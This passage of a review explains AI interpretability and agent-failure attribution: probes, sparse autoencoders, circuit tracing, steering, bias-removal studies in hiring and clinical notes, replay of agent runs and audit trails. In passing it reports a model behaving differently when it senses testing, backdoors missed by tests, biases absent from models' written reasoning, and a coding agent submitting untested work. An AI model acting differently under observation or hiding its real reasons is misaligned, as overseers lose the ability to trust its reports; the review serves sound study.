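so $\lambda$ is just accuracy on another scale. A model with a high "cost of information" is one that made more mistakes, for whatever reason. The estimates are also unstable. With the same even mixture of distortions, GPT-5.2's cost was 0.63 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the larger one, which moved it ahead of GPT-3.5.

Zhao and Abdi's published numbers do not fully support their description of the fit as close. For GPT-5.2, the formula gives about 83 per cent accuracy on clean text and 72 per cent with half the words distorted, whereas the model's reported accuracy was 88.5 and 83.5 per cent. They also sent comments to the models in batches that shared the same correct label, which may have made the labels easier to guess. All four models passed a statistical test for consistency with rational inattention, but many other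 processes could produce choices that pass.

### Influence without a mechanism

A well-controlled edit can establish that a fact affected an answer, but not how. When the bake-sale question asked who is generally incompetent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose. When Matton and colleagues removed the details about the men's wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The researchers attribute this to safety training that discourages judgments about social groups. That is plausible, but the models might also have learned the same caution from ordinary text in pretraining, and the edits cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

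If an insurer's agent assigned foreign drivers five more points of liability, the cause might be a stereotype about their driving or an assumption that they did not know the local rules. The difference would matter to the insurer because correcting the assumption might only require a line in the agent's instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to tell such causes apart, and point to research that has traced similar biases to representations inside models.

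A result also does not automatically extend to kinds of claim that the insurer did not test. An automated search can try many more edits than a person could, but it tests only the concepts that someone or some model has proposed. If a particular phrase triggered a backdoor, the insurer could run every test in this section and still miss the backdoor unless an edit happened to include that phrase.

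## What can be learned from inside a finished model?

A researcher who has a model's weights can record its activations while it processes a claim and search them for the cause of a decision. Some tools check whether the activations contain a particular concept. Others list the concepts present, trace how one leads to another, or put the result into words. Each tool produces a hypothesis about the model, and the best test is to change the activations and see whether the decision changes as predicted.

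### Probes

To find out whether the crash agent's model represents an admission of fault, a researcher can train a probe. They collect driver statements, have people mark the ones that admit fault, record the model's activations at one layer and train a small classifier to predict the marks from them. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each of them a weight, $b$ is a constant and $g$ turns the total into a probability. The researcher then measures its accuracy on statements it has not seen.

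High accuracy suggests that the information is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanies admissions of fault, such as longer statements. Later layers may not use the information, which could be left over from earlier processing. A complicated probe can also compute the property itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple ones. They also describe a check called a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probes score 92 per cent on the real labels and 60 per cent on the random ones, only the 32-point difference is evidence that the information is in the activations.

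To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can remove it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This deletes only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. If the liability figure then changes, the deleted part mattered. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped tool choices by pushing activations, which is stronger evidence than their probe's predictions because it shows that the activations affect the choice.

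### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder builds its own list of concepts, without labels. A network called the encoder, $E$, converts the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero. A decoder, $D$, then tries to rebuild the activations from the few entries that remain. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right], \qquad z = E(h)$$

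The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$. A feature is one entry in $z$ together with its direction, the column of $D$ that the entry multiplies. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise the program could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations, by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions in proportion.

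The features come without names, so a language model usually labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These labels can be wrong for a new kind of text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, applied existing features to hospital notes and found that one labelled as vehicle repairs responded to replacement heart valves. They had to relabel the features using clinical text.

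Other faults come from the training itself. In *absorption*, a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on the word "short". This happens because the loss function penalises the total strength of the active features. If the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions at right angles, each of length 1, one for starting with S and one for the rest of the word, then two features of strength 1 rebuild it exactly, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. One feature pointing halfway between them also rebuilds it exactly, with strength $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. Similarly, an "admission of fault" feature could fail to activate on "I am so sorry", and an auditor who watched only that feature would miss the admission.

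*Splitting* happens when a larger autoencoder breaks one feature into several. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into one for investment banks and one for river banks, or it might become several that merely detect the word. Features are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear. Common, clear features tend to recur but rare ones vary, which is a problem for an auditor looking for something rare.

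Finally, the rebuilt activations are not the originals, and a model that runs on them predicts less well. Researchers often report the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{removed}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{removed}}}$$

Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 8.0 when the layer's activations are set to zero, and is 2.3 with the rebuilt activations. The score is then 0.95, which sounds high partly because the comparison is with a broken model. The lost performance may also be concentrated in unusual cases.

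A good score on standard measures of interpretability cannot show that an autoencoder feature reflects something the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, cites experiments on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings, autoencoder features from these models scored about as well as features from trained models.

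### Tracing a circuit through a substitute

An autoencoder lists the concepts at one layer but does not show how "admits fault" leads to "80 per cent". Ameisen and colleagues developed a method for tracing such links in 2025, and Barez and colleagues describe it in detail. The method replaces the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features trained to imitate the neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

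The researcher runs the substitute on one prompt, keeping the original model's attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales activations. At each layer, the program adds a correction for whatever the features got wrong. The substitute then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and each feature's influence on another is a matter of addition. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

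$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} v_t^\top J_\ell\, u_{s,\ell}$$

where $z_s$ is how active $s$ is, $u_{s,\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ carries that through the network to where $t$ reads, and $v_t$ is the direction $t$ responds to. If "admits fault" has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.4 to the input of "driver liable", the influence is 0.8. Drawing these influences as arrows gives an attribution graph. It can have far too many arrows to read, so the researcher prunes it and groups similar features.

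The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not show why the model attended to the apology and not to the rain. It also does not explain the corrections, which can be large. When the researchers dropped the corrections and replaced the neurons entirely with features, an 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Barez and colleagues add that the imitation is better for recalling facts than for complicated reasoning, so a graph of a liability decision might be less complete than one of a simple factual answer. Training the features for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model, took about 3,844 hours on H100 graphics processors, though researchers can reuse them on any number of prompts.

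### Putting activations into words

The simplest way to read activations as text is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would have produced there. It needs no training, but it shows which words the activations favour, not what the layer is doing. A verbaliser is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. LatentQA, one method for training a verbaliser, gives the model being studied an instruction, such as to reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and records its activations. The verbaliser then learns to answer questions about how that model will reply. Once the verbaliser has trained on many such examples, an insurer could in principle ask it, "Does the model treat this apology as an admission?"

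The verbaliser may produce a description that is plausible but made up. Activations often contain enough information to recover much of the original text, so the verbaliser could recover "I am so sorry" and infer how a reader would interpret it without detecting how the model processed it. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found this failure to be severe and widespread. A fair test therefore needs a fact that is in the activations but cannot be inferred from the text. Researchers can also alter the activations and check whether both the description and the model's behaviour change as expected.

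### Changing the activations

Researchers commonly intervene in three ways. *Ablation* removes part of the network's activity by setting it to zero or to its average. *Steering* strengthens a concept, such as "admits fault", by adding its direction to the activations. *Patching* copies activations from one run into another.

In the invented crash claim, the agent gave 80 per cent with the apology and 74 without it. Suppose a researcher suspects that certain features produce the apology's effect. They run the agent on the full statement, but replace those features' activations with the ones from the run without the apology. If the figure falls to 75, the patch has removed five of the six percentage points the apology added.

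A circuit that explains the apology's effect should be necessary, so that removing it removes the effect, and sufficient, so that it produces the effect when everything outside it is switched off or held at neutral values. Barez and colleagues score both:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{alone}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

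If $M$ is the number of points the apology adds, necessity here is $1 - 1/6$, or 0.83. If the circuit alone produces three of the six points, sufficiency is 0.5, and something outside the circuit accounts for the other half.

Either test alone is too easy to pass. A necessary component may not explain the behaviour, just as a factory needs power to make anything but the power supply doesn't explain how its products are made. A sufficient circuit may be a backup that the model does not normally use, or a product of the search, like the circuit that Drori's pruning program found for a nonsense rule. Requiring a circuit to pass both tests can be too strict, since a backup may take over when the researcher removes the real circuit, so the real one looks unnecessary. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, but they cite no study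 for that range.

A successful patch can also create the route it appears to reveal. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case of this from 2024, which can be illustrated with two numbers. The first is 1 when the statement contains an apology and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the liability figure but is always 0 on ordinary statements. A researcher patches along the direction halfway between them, copying from a run with an apology, $(1, 0)$, into one without, $(0, 0)$. The result is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Because the second number is now active, liability rises, and the researcher concludes that the direction carries the apology, even though the apology never affects the figure in ordinary use.

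Edits to autoencoder features need one more precaution. If the researcher changes $z$ to $z'$ and replaces the activations with the rebuilt version, the outcome mixes the effect of the edit with the reconstruction error. Adding only the difference avoids this:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) made internal edits to models that screen job applicants. They gave the models real CVs from the IT sector, changed the name to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and compared how often each group got an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

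In a simple version of the task, the anti-bias instruction worked and the gaps were small. The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Averaged over four versions of the instruction, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With some individual versions, gaps in the study reached 15 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, as Arcuschin and colleagues also found. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description did not eliminate the bias.

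Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the written reasoning of the commercial models that showed a significant bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 CVs on which changing the applicant's group flipped the decision, and again found no mention of either. Some of those flips were probably random, but a gap that large in one direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

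To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks took a separate set of artificial prompts and averaged a model's activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction $u$ for race and another for sex. While the model read a CV, they moved its activations along each direction to a neutral point:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\bigl(v \cdot u_d - b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $d$ stands for race or sex, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If white applicants average 3 on the race direction and Black applicants average 1, every applicant's value is set to 2. The researchers applied this edit at every layer and every token. They had first tried setting the value to zero, but that left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

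The edit reduced the gap to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when the researchers replaced names with a mention of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Since the prompts used to find the directions stated or signalled race in other ways, this is good evidence that the directions capture something more general than names.

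The cost in accuracy depended on the model. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

On tasks where the models had shown no bias, the share of applicants they accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. Neither figure measures whether the models chose better or worse candidates, and most prompts had no detailed job description to judge them against.

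The researchers checked the written reasoning in commercial models but could edit only open ones. The study therefore does not show the same model both leaving a bias out of its reasoning and losing that bias after an edit. An employer that rents a closed model could repeat the CV test but would need the provider's help to make the edit.

### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace had less success with a different kind of edit. They ran discharge summaries through two small open models, the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, and used autoencoders to extract about 16,000 features from each. They then trained a probe on the features to predict whether the patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive feature in each model responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, and in the smaller model to gunshot wounds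 and incarceration. That feature alone scored a random Black patient higher than a random white one 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 72 per cent in the larger.

Next, they gave the models summaries of 500 hospital stays, asked whether the patient might become belligerent, and told the models to state the patient's race first. Steering the models by strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the equivalent features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race.

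The comparison with white patients makes it unlikely that the edit only damaged the model. But the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The edit may also have changed more than the patient's race, since the feature they strengthened responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration and may suggest violence directly.

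Removing the feature helped in an artificial task. When the researchers asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition, most of the patients were Black:

| Condition | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing race-related features hardly helped on more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition or should get pain relief. The models gave slightly different scores to otherwise identical Black and white patients in all five tests. Removing seven to nine such features had no effect on this gap in three tests and reduced it slightly in two. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

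Ahsan and Wallace suggest that on realistic notes a model's representation of race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts. That would fit their results, but the autoencoder could also have missed part of the representation, for example through absorption. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer without an autoencoder, which may be why their method worked better, though their models and tasks also differed. A hospital could not safely assume that either result would hold for its own system.

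### Searching the activations of legislative summaries

Training an autoencoder or a verbaliser takes a lot of compute, which raises the question of what the training adds. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduces HARP, an alternative that needs no training. HARP stores about 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with its surrounding text, from some 3,900 general documents. An AI agent receives an unknown activation without its source text. It searches for similar stored activations, reads their texts, proposes a theme, subtracts that theme's direction from the unknown activation, and searches again using what remains.

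One test used 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress. The researchers averaged the activations over each summary and used each method to identify the five main concepts. A language model then judged the answers against the summary and against concepts that people had listed. Across the bill summaries and a set of short Wikipedia passages, HARP covered roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the content as an autoencoder or a verbaliser called an activation oracle. About a quarter of the oracle's concepts for the bills duplicated earlier ones.

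However, HARP had an advantage because it got help that the other methods did not. Its store contained few legal documents, so at first it found nothing close to the bills' subject matter. The researchers added some legal documents, none of them from the test, and its performance recovered. Being able to fix the problem by adding documents is a convenience of the method.

A second problem with the bill test is that anyone with the bill can find its main concepts by reading it. Looking inside a model is worthwhile when the activations contain something that the text does not. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this with models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle guessed the word or something closely related 80 per cent of the time, HARP 73 per cent and the autoencoder 51 per cent. When the secret was whether a model had learned to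 assume its user was male or female, HARP was right 94 per cent of the time, the oracle 91 and the autoencoder 72. So training can add something, but it did not add much in these tests. HARP finds what an activation resembles, which is not necessarily what the model uses to decide.

### Complete mechanisms or useful tools?

Results like these have divided the field. In 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks a measurable task related to safety and starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the chain of thought. It tries more complicated methods only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once hoped for much more. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, described the most ambitious version of that hope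 as "probably dead".

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested by steering along a direction in its activations, which let them observe how it behaved without that awareness. They did not need to know the full mechanism, and this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

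Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, Leo Gao of OpenAI accepts that current tools fall far short. He proposes measuring progress against loose standards first, then tightening them until a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and explains it with no loss of performance. The weight-sparse models are one attempt to meet the strictest standard by changing how the network is built. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected on different grounds, arguing that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's theories would prove useful.

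Interpretability methods have a mixed record against simple baselines, and autoencoders have compared poorly. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point to a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. They want researchers to show that their findings lead to decisions nobody would otherwise have made. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where a plain difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the same method applied to autoencoder features scored 42.3. On the realistic clinical tasks, the instruction not to assume anything about race worked better than removing features. But in the hiring study, the internal edit succeeded where such instructions had failed, and it was itself a simple method built from averages.

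The pragmatic standard seems right for a known concern that someone can measure, such as a gap in interview rates, because an employer can check whether the gap closed without knowing every step in between. It helps much less with a fault that nobody has thought to measure, because there is no baseline to beat or score to improve. The ambitious approach is meant for such faults, but so far it has no tool that can settle whether a model has one. An auditor cannot say that an attribution graph includes everything important if it keeps the model's top prediction only half the time once the corrections are removed.

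## How can an agent's whole run be explained?

Most of the methods described so far explain a single answer. In an agent's run, the effects of an early bad decision may not show until many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes.

### A log with six steps

Suppose the crash agent now also decides whether the driver's policy covers the accident, and it refuses the claim. Its log reads:

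| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the driver's statement | Left turn in the rain, hit a motorcycle in June |
| 2 | Searches for the driver's policy by name | A policy number |
| 3 | Opens that policy | "Lapsed 31 March" |
| 4 | Looks up the rule on turning across traffic | A duty to give way |
| 5 | Sets the driver's share of liability | 80 per cent |
| 6 | Refuses the claim | File note: "Policy not in force" |

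The driver had taken out a new policy in April, but the search did not return it. An analyst who hid words from the last prompt would find that the lapse date caused the refusal. Tracing a circuit might show how the date led to the word "refuse". Both findings would be correct, and the file note accurately summarizes the document the agent read. But by step 6 the wrong policy is already part of the prompt, so explaining step 6 does not reveal that step 2 went wrong.

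An adjuster could find this mistake by checking the policy database, but in a run of 200 steps, she would first need to know which step to check.

### Asking a reader to find the mistake

The easiest approach is to give the log to another language model and ask which step was the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with the responsible steps marked. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the 2025 paper reported 25.5 per cent accuracy at finding the marked step on one part of the benchmark and 8.8 per cent on the other. The 2026 paper adds that such scores should be compared with a baseline, because someone who knows where in a run the marked steps usually fall could guess fairly well without reading the log.

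More complete logs make the marked step easier to find. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and recorded each step's inputs and outputs. An AI agent that could search these full records found the marked step 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun parts of the system to test its guesses raised its success rate from 30 to 33 per cent.

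The marked steps are also human judgments, made by reading a finished run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a run is not enough to tell the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to change the suspected cause and run the agent again.

### Replaying a run

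*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. To test step 2, an engineer restores the run as it stood at that point, replaces the search result with the April policy, and lets the agent continue. If the agent now accepts the claim, correcting step 2 was enough to prevent the failure. Making the agent search again at step 3 might also prevent it, so the definition specifies the earliest such step.

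This test requires someone who knows what the right result would have been. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, use a method that only requires knowing whether the final outcome was right. They restart the agent many times from each point in the run, without changing anything, and estimate

$$V(h_t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid h_t]$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened up to and including step $t$. The loss at that step is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. Invented results for the crash claim might look like this:

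| Restart point | Correct decisions in 50 restarts | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 45 | – |
| After step 1 | 45 | 0 points |
| After step 2 | 6 | 78 points |
| After step 3 | 5 | 2 points |
| After step 4 | 1 | 8 points |
| After step 5 | 0 | 2 points |

The agent usually handles this claim correctly, but this run mostly failed at step 2. The few times it later succeeded, the agent noticed the mistake and searched again.

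Restarting compares a run with the agent's usual performance, so it can miss a habitual mistake. If the agent always searched by name and always got the lapsed policy, every restart would fail, so no step would show a loss. Replacing the search result would still reveal the fault.

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a wider set of changes. An engineer can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the agent's record of earlier steps, or switch to another model partway through. Forcing the agent to search by registration number would test whether its choice of search was at fault. Editing the record can change what the agent does even when the facts stay the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was attributed to a user, a tool or stored memory than when it was attributed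 to the model's own reasoning.

Shah also points out that redrawing an early step redraws everything after it. Step 1 of the crash run therefore appears to be the cause, because restarting from before it gives 45 successes in 50. To correct for this, he picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically clear effect. In the invented example that is step 4, because restarts from just before it still succeed 5 times in 50. This rule finds the last real chance to save the run, whereas the largest drop in the chance of success was at step 2. The result also depends on the number of restarts. With only eight at each point, rare successes would be hard to distinguish from none, and the rule would probably pick step 2.

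Two steps may also cause a failure only in combination. Shah divides the blame between them with the Shapley value, the rule that SHAP uses to divide a prediction among phrases. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about zero. He checked his methods against known causes only in small artificial examples like this one, and he used simulated tools. An insurer would also need simulated tools, because replaying a real payment could pay the claim twice.

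### Why one replay is not enough

Suppose an engineer suspects the traffic rule at step 4, changes it and reruns the whole claim, and the agent accepts the claim. This is almost no evidence that the rule caused the failure, because 90 per cent of fresh runs succeed anyway. The engineer needs to compare many restarts from the same point, with and without the change. A small sample can also make success look impossible when it is only unlikely. If the true chance of success after step 2 is 12 per cent, eight restarts from there will all fail about 36 per cent of the time.

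Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' results vary between runs. They ran 12 combinations of model, settings and harness ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst overall score was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from how the software picks tokens. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is ranked most likely.

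In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens before the runs diverged. One run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory and succeeded. Runs of a single office task can vary even more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

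A replay can also go wrong because the engineer has not restored everything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points and restored it, using a fixed program instead of a language model to choose the actions. The saved files were identical, but the continuation differed from the original at 9 of the 24 points when simulated tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state left out the position in the random-number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Five restored copies agreed with one another every time, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. Once the researchers restored that position too, the differences disappeared.

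The final score was the same in every case, and the experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour. They are still a good reason to check that an unchanged replay matches the original run before interpreting a changed one.

### Where failed runs went wrong

Shen and colleagues applied their method to 47 failed runs by a coding agent, using 15,576 restarts, or about 331 per run. They then asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 66 per cent of the steps the models named, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step where it fell most. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer reported one in only 1 of those 10 runs, but when the researchers tested 10 of the steps the engineer had named, 5 also showed no drop in the chance of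 success.

These numbers somewhat understate how well the judges did. Some tests used only 16 restarts before and after a step, too few to reliably detect a small loss, and in simulations the method found the exact step with the largest loss only 28 per cent of the time. The measurements were still useful for deciding where to restart. The researchers estimate that restarting where a fresh attempt was clearly better than continuing raised expected success from 44 to 57 per cent, while restarting at a judge's chosen step lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

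In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so it made little sense to look for one step that caused the failure. The largest loss typically came about 28 per cent of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The agent was usually reading something at that step, as in the crash claim, but three-quarters of all steps were reading steps.

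The method works only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds, and only 21 of the 150 tasks were suitable. The researchers could exactly reconstruct 70 of the 94 runs they tried. They found a similar pattern with a second, weaker agent, but both agents used Qwen models to repair software. 331 restarts might be reasonable for an insurer after a serious error, but not for every complaint.

### Describing what agents do

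Other researchers summarise behaviour across many runs instead of looking for the cause of one failure. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act-ONOMY, a vocabulary built from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, divided into 46 narrower actions and 120 detailed categories. A language model reads each turn of a run and labels phrases in the agent's reasoning and actions that indicate a behaviour. Each label comes with the supporting quotation, so a person can check it.

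Two of the researchers tested the vocabulary by independently labelling 20 new sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.87 for broad actions and 0.72 for narrower ones. A language model's agreement with one of them was 0.74 for broad actions and 0.71 for narrower ones. The sentences came from research papers, which are tidier than agent logs. The researchers also say that using the detailed labels for diagnosis needs more validation.

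Carrying out actions made up 29.5 per cent of the labels for one software agent, SWE-Agent, and 17.3 per cent for another, HyperAgent, which had more reasoning labels. In one failed run, SWE-Agent wrote that it should test its change, noted that it could not run the necessary server, and submitted the work anyway. The researchers checked 32 more runs for this pattern and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

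The crash agent's refusal has a similar flaw, because the agent never checked whether the driver had renewed. Labels like these could help an insurer find other claims where the agent skipped a check. The insurer would still need replay to learn whether checking would have changed the outcome.

### Audit trails

All of these methods depend on what the insurer kept. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a single record, in order of time, of technical events and the human decisions that authorised them. They focus on versions, settings and approvals. Reconstructing the crash claim would also require the text and tool results the agent received:

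| Record | What it could settle in the crash claim |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the refusal followed an update |
| Standing instructions and prompts | Whether they told the agent to look for renewals |
| Retrieved text | Which policy the agent read |
| Tool calls and results | How it searched and what the database returned |
| Approvals and exceptions | Who let it refuse claims without review |

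The trail must also be hard to alter unnoticed. Each entry $e_i$ gets a digital fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint:

$$c_i = H(e_i, c_{i-1})$$

Changing the search result at step 2 would change its fingerprint and every later one. An insurer that controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating those fingerprints, so the proposal allows for digital signatures and outside timestamps. The fingerprints also can't reveal events that were never recorded.

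Privacy limits what an organisation should keep. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing fingerprints and redacted summaries where possible, with links to fuller records under stricter access. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a policy document has not changed, but not to read the document or replay the run. The results with and without inputs in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggest that an insurer loses much of its ability to investigate if it deletes the full records.

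Even a complete trail provides traceability "but not causal explanation", as the researchers put it. In one of their examples, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which version was running and who approved it, but the bank would still have to work out why that customer got that advice. For the crash claim, the trail would show that the search returned the lapsed policy at step 2, but not why it missed the new one or why the agent did not look further at step 3.

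### What builders want to see

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems. Several wanted logs much like these. One wanted to see what information each agent had at every moment, because corrupted information could lead to a wrong decision. Another wanted to know what information an agent had fetched, why it had chosen a tool, and how the agents had influenced one another.

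They disagreed about who needs this. One believed it was too early to design transparency for users and that developers should come first. Another said developers need detail to isolate faults, while users benefit more from a clear account of how the system works and its strengths and weaknesses. Others emphasised keeping records for compliance.

The "catch-22" in the title is that customers need transparency to rely on a system in the long term, but first want proof that it works. Another builder observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late to explain that run, because an insurer cannot replay a claim it did not log. The study is small, comes from a single company, and did not include people affected by an agent's decisions.

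### Letting the model explain itself

A claims lawyer may want to ask questions instead of reading a log. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should teach people about itself through a multi-turn conversation. "Agentic" here describes the model's active role as a teacher, so the idea applies to any language model, whether or not it runs as an agent. Under this proposal, the model keeps track of what the person knows and offers help without waiting for the right question, and the person learns to predict the model better.

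In the crash claim, the model might infer that the lawyer understands traffic law but assumes the agent checked every policy under the driver's name. It could then explain, unprompted, that it opened only one. Kim and colleagues give more ambitious examples, such as a chess program that teaches grandmasters ideas no human has had, or a model that discusses its behaviour while researchers alter its activations. These examples are hypothetical, and the paper presents an argument without reporting an experiment.

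They warn that a conversation may leave out important behaviour, which makes their approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. For that work they prefer to inspect the model directly, although they suggest that contradictions between a model's explanations and its altered activations might expose deception. The explanations are also hard to evaluate because they depend on the person's replies, so two lawyers asking about the same refusal could come away with different accounts. A written summary at the end would give them something to compare, but it could repeat any errors in the conversation.

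Honest explanations can fail too, if the explainer accepts bad information. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested this on an agent that estimates electricity demand from German grid data and chooses an action. A separate language model explains each choice. The test added a false 600 megawatts to the agent's readings at each step, which moved its estimate by 490 megawatts, or about 0.9 per cent of the grid's capacity. The explainer was tested in versions using GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini, and none of the 30 explanations flagged the problem.

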